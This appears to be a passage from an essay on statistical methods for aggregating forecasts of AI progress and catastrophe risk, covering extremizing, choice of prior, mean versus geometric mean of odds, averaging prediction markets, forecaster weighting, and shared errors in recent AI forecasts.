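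Researchers choose the extremizing factor by testing it on questions with known outcomes. Dana and colleagues used a factor of 2, based on an earlier year of the IARPA tournament. On their scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, a simple average of their traders' stated beliefs scored 0.283. Using only the latest fifth of the answers lowered the score to 0.249, then giving more weight to people with good records lowered it to 0.217, and extremizing lowered it to 0.210. Extremizing contributed the least of the three steps, and it didn't improve market prices.

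Nobody can tune the factor for HLMI or an AI catastrophe, because no such question has been resolved. Using a factor tuned on the tournament could cause large errors. In the example of the 1% belief, a factor of about 1.12 would undo the effect of noise and bring the average back from 1.6% to 1%. A factor of 2 would reduce it to 0.03%, nearly 40 times too low. Satopää and colleagues found that even within the tournament, recalibration, an adjustment of this kind, could add noise to forecasts made weeks ahead, apparently by treating irrelevant evidence as information.

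The direction of the adjustment is also uncertain. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, the adjustment should move a forecast away from the prior probability, meaning what forecasters would have believed before they looked at their separate evidence. That is the same as moving away from 50% only if the prior is 50%. Suppose the average estimate of some AI catastrophe is 2%. Doubling its distance from 50% in log-odds gives 0.04%. But if the prior was 0.1%, because catastrophes of that size are rare, the average forecaster has found evidence that the risk is unusually high. Doubling the distance from 0.1% then gives 29%, about 700 times the other result.

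Sevilla, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the choice of prior on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, about 36% of which had resolved "yes". A prior of 36% gave a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for a prior of 50% and 0.116 for the average of log-odds without extremizing. Sevilla points out that this was partly hindsight, because the 36% came from the outcomes of the same questions. His extremizing factor, which approaches 1.73 for large groups, came from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden. It gives the best guaranteed result when an adversary may choose, within certain limits, how information is spread among the forecasters.

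A reader of Sevilla's post suggested using the final forecast on an earlier question with the same wording as the prior. This would work for repeated AI surveys, but extremizing could magnify noise. If experts said 1% last year and 2% this year, extremizing would push the figure above 2%, on the assumption that they reacted too little to the news, but some of the rise may be random error.

Sometimes a combined forecast should instead be less extreme than the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is the case. Noise is one possible reason. The Bayesian method in the tournament study can move the average toward the prior when there are few forecasters and their answers are very noisy.

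### Mean, median or geometric mean

The geometric mean of odds is the average of the log-odds, converted back into a probability. On Sevilla's Metaculus questions, it was slightly more accurate than the median or the mean of probabilities. But 36% of those questions resolved "yes", so they are weak evidence about which method suits risks near 1%, where the three can give very different results.

Suppose 11 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 11 others put it at 20%. These percentages were the final medians of the skeptics and the concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The table shows the combined forecast and how it changes when one more person joins either side.

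| Group | Mean of probabilities | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 at 0.12% and 11 at 20% | 10.1% | anywhere from 0.12% to 20% | 1.7% |
| 12 at 0.12% and 11 at 20% | 9.6% | 0.12% | 1.5% |
| 11 at 0.12% and 12 at 20% | 10.5% | 20% | 1.9% |

The median is least affected by noise when opinions cluster around one value, since one person's typing error hardly moves it. Here it is the least stable of the three, because it falls in whichever group is larger, even if only by one member.

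The best argument for the mean treats the two groups' forecasts as rival hypotheses. If a government thinks each group is equally likely to be right, it should put the chance of catastrophe at half of 0.12% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. The geometric mean is about 1.5%. Even if every skeptic answered 0%, the mean would still be 10%, but a single skeptic moving from 0.12% to one in a billion would noticeably lower the geometric mean, even though both answers are close to zero for most purposes.

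But the argument assumes the answers are settled opinions. If the high answers are mostly random errors, the mean exaggerates the risk. The geometric mean is then better because it cancels errors that are symmetric in log-odds.

With duplicates, researchers can use each method for the part of the spread it suits. They would ask everyone at least twice, average each person's answers in log-odds to reduce the noise, and then average the resulting probabilities across people to preserve the disagreement. In the survey with a mean of 16%, if 40% of the variance is noise, two answers per person would lower the mean to about 14%, roughly halfway to the 12% that would remain with no noise. Researchers would still have to replace answers of 0% with some small number before averaging in log-odds.

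### Duplicate markets and unequal weights

Duplicate prices for the same event can also be averaged, though traders' beliefs affect prices in a complicated way. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) summarizes two views of this relationship. In one, traders value money logarithmically, and the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their budgets. Under that model, a single market with the traders from both markets would have a price equal to the average of the two prices, weighted by the money behind each.

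The economist Charles Manski objected that we can learn much less from a price with other kinds of traders. Suppose all traders have equal budgets and bet everything on the side they think is underpriced. If a YES share costs 15 cents and a NO share costs 85, the two sides buy equal numbers of shares only if 15% of traders buy YES. We then know only that 15% of traders believe the chance is above 15% and the rest believe it is below. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. Crane and Strumpf argue that findings about crowd averages don't apply to markets, because market prices depend mainly on a small number of active traders.

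The evidence is mixed on whether busier markets should get more weight. Crane and Strumpf calculated better scores for the big markets than for PredictIt in the presidential race. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the same election cycle in which PredictIt was more accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket, despite far less trading. That analysis counted how often a market did better than chance, and critics say this measure rewards cautious prices.

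Averaging only reduces the noise that the markets don't share. In the earlier example of two markets with a noise standard deviation of 0.56 log-odds and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the noise in their average still has a standard deviation of 0.53. The 2–4% gaps between platforms that Gebele and Matthes found come partly from fees and rules, so the first step is to adjust for these. Contracts that cover different events, such as an AGI announcement by OpenAI and one by any company, shouldn't be averaged.

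Markets can also share a bias, which averaging their prices does not remove. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared prices with outcomes for 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. More than a month before contracts closed, Kalshi prices were generally too close to 50%. To match how often the events happened, their log-odds had to be multiplied by 1.73 for politics, 1.74 for sports and 0.96 for entertainment. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%. Le has no separate category for AI. Applying the politics factor to a 15% chance of an AGI announcement would lower it to about 5%, while the entertainment factor would raise it to 16%. The choice of category would therefore change the forecast far more than averaging two prices that differ by three points.

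If one forecast is noisier than another and their errors are independent, each forecast's ideal weight is proportional to one divided by its noise variance. Suppose two markets have noise variances of 0.06 and 0.24. The first should get 80% of the weight, which gives a combined variance of 0.048. Equal weights would give 0.075, which is worse than using the first market alone.

Weighting human forecasters by steadiness makes less difference, because their stable disagreement is usually larger than their noise. If the stable variance is 1.75, a forecaster with a noise variance of 0.25 should get only about 1.4 times the weight of one with a noise variance of 1. Such weights would also favor people who repeat a memorized figure.

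Weights based on accuracy would be better if they could be trusted. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that small groups of elite forecasters beat groups about three times as large, in both markets and polls. The difference between markets and polls was too small to distinguish from chance. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of language models' forecasts, likewise learned its weights from past forecasts. Nobody has past forecasts of transformative AI to learn from, and weights learned from ordinary questions may not carry over. Alexander described the same gap in knowledge for AI forecasting programs.

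Some theorists therefore look for rules that combine forecasts without using the forecasters' track records. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) searches for methods that limit the worst possible error when nobody knows the experts' priors or what information each of them has. Forecasts about AI fit this description, but a rule designed for the worst case may be too cautious in typical cases.

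### Keeping camps apart

In the table above, nobody believed the combined figures of 10% or 1.7%. A planner who sees only a combined figure might prepare for a moderate risk, when half of the forecasters think the risk is serious and half think it is negligible. Reporting 0.12% and 20% separately shows the disagreement and lets readers decide how much they trust each group. Someone who gives the worried group a 10% chance of being right gets a combined risk of 2.1%, while someone who gives it a 50% chance gets 10.1%.

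Averaging within each camp still reduces noise, but by less than averaging everyone together, because each camp has fewer people. If 50 experts are split into two equal camps, each camp's average has twice the noise variance of the average of all 50.

Noise can make experts seem to fall into opposing camps when they actually agree. Suppose researchers divide 100 experts into a high and a low group according to their answers to one question. The two groups will differ even if all the experts have the same underlying opinion, because people with upward errors end up in the high group. Researchers can find out how much of the difference is real by asking everyone again. With a reliability of 0.6 and bell-shaped answers, the groups would differ by 1.6 standard deviations on the first answer and by about 0.96 on the second, even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers should therefore use one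 round of answers to form the camps and another to measure the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues came close to this by choosing their skeptics based on forecasts from the earlier tournament.

Dividing people into two camps is also a simplification. Many people's opinions lie between 0.12% and 20%, and that study deliberately excluded them. For a group whose opinions are spread smoothly, a chart of everyone's answers would represent them more accurately than an arbitrary division into two.

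### Errors that everyone makes

None of these methods corrects an error that nearly all forecasters make, and forecasters recently made one. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most LEAP panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
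| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

More forecasters of the same kind would not have helped. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was higher than most, but it was still 3.5 log-odds below the score that AI had reached by September. That gap is about five times the noise in one person's answer in the worked example. More than 1,000 researchers took part in the survey that produced the date of 2054, so the sampling error in their median was small, and the median was wrong because the researchers' opinions were wrong.

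Not all forecasts had these errors. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

A skeptic could reply that one period of surprises is only one sample, because faster progress in AI would affect all five rows in the table. If the errors on such questions have a correlation of 0.5, five questions provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of questions would provide more than two independent ones would. Todd's explanation of his own mistakes supports this objection. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. When the faster trend continued, those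 forecasts were all too low.

Forecasts from the 2022 tournament are only partly independent of the ones Todd scored. Both groups in the tournament also expected AI to win gold at the mathematics Olympiad years later than it did. They made that forecast well before the ones Todd scored, so underestimating progress is not confined to a single year's forecasts. But the outcome came from the same burst of progress, and in a slower period the same habits could produce overestimates.

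This makes the bias hard to correct. Moving every date for HLMI earlier because forecasters underestimated progress in 2025 makes sense only if they are still making the same mistake. Todd says that he had adjusted to the faster trend by the end of that year, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward. Between 2025 and 2026, LEAP's panelists raised their estimates of AI's impact. Applying a correction for the old errors to forecasts that people have already revised could count the same surprise twice.
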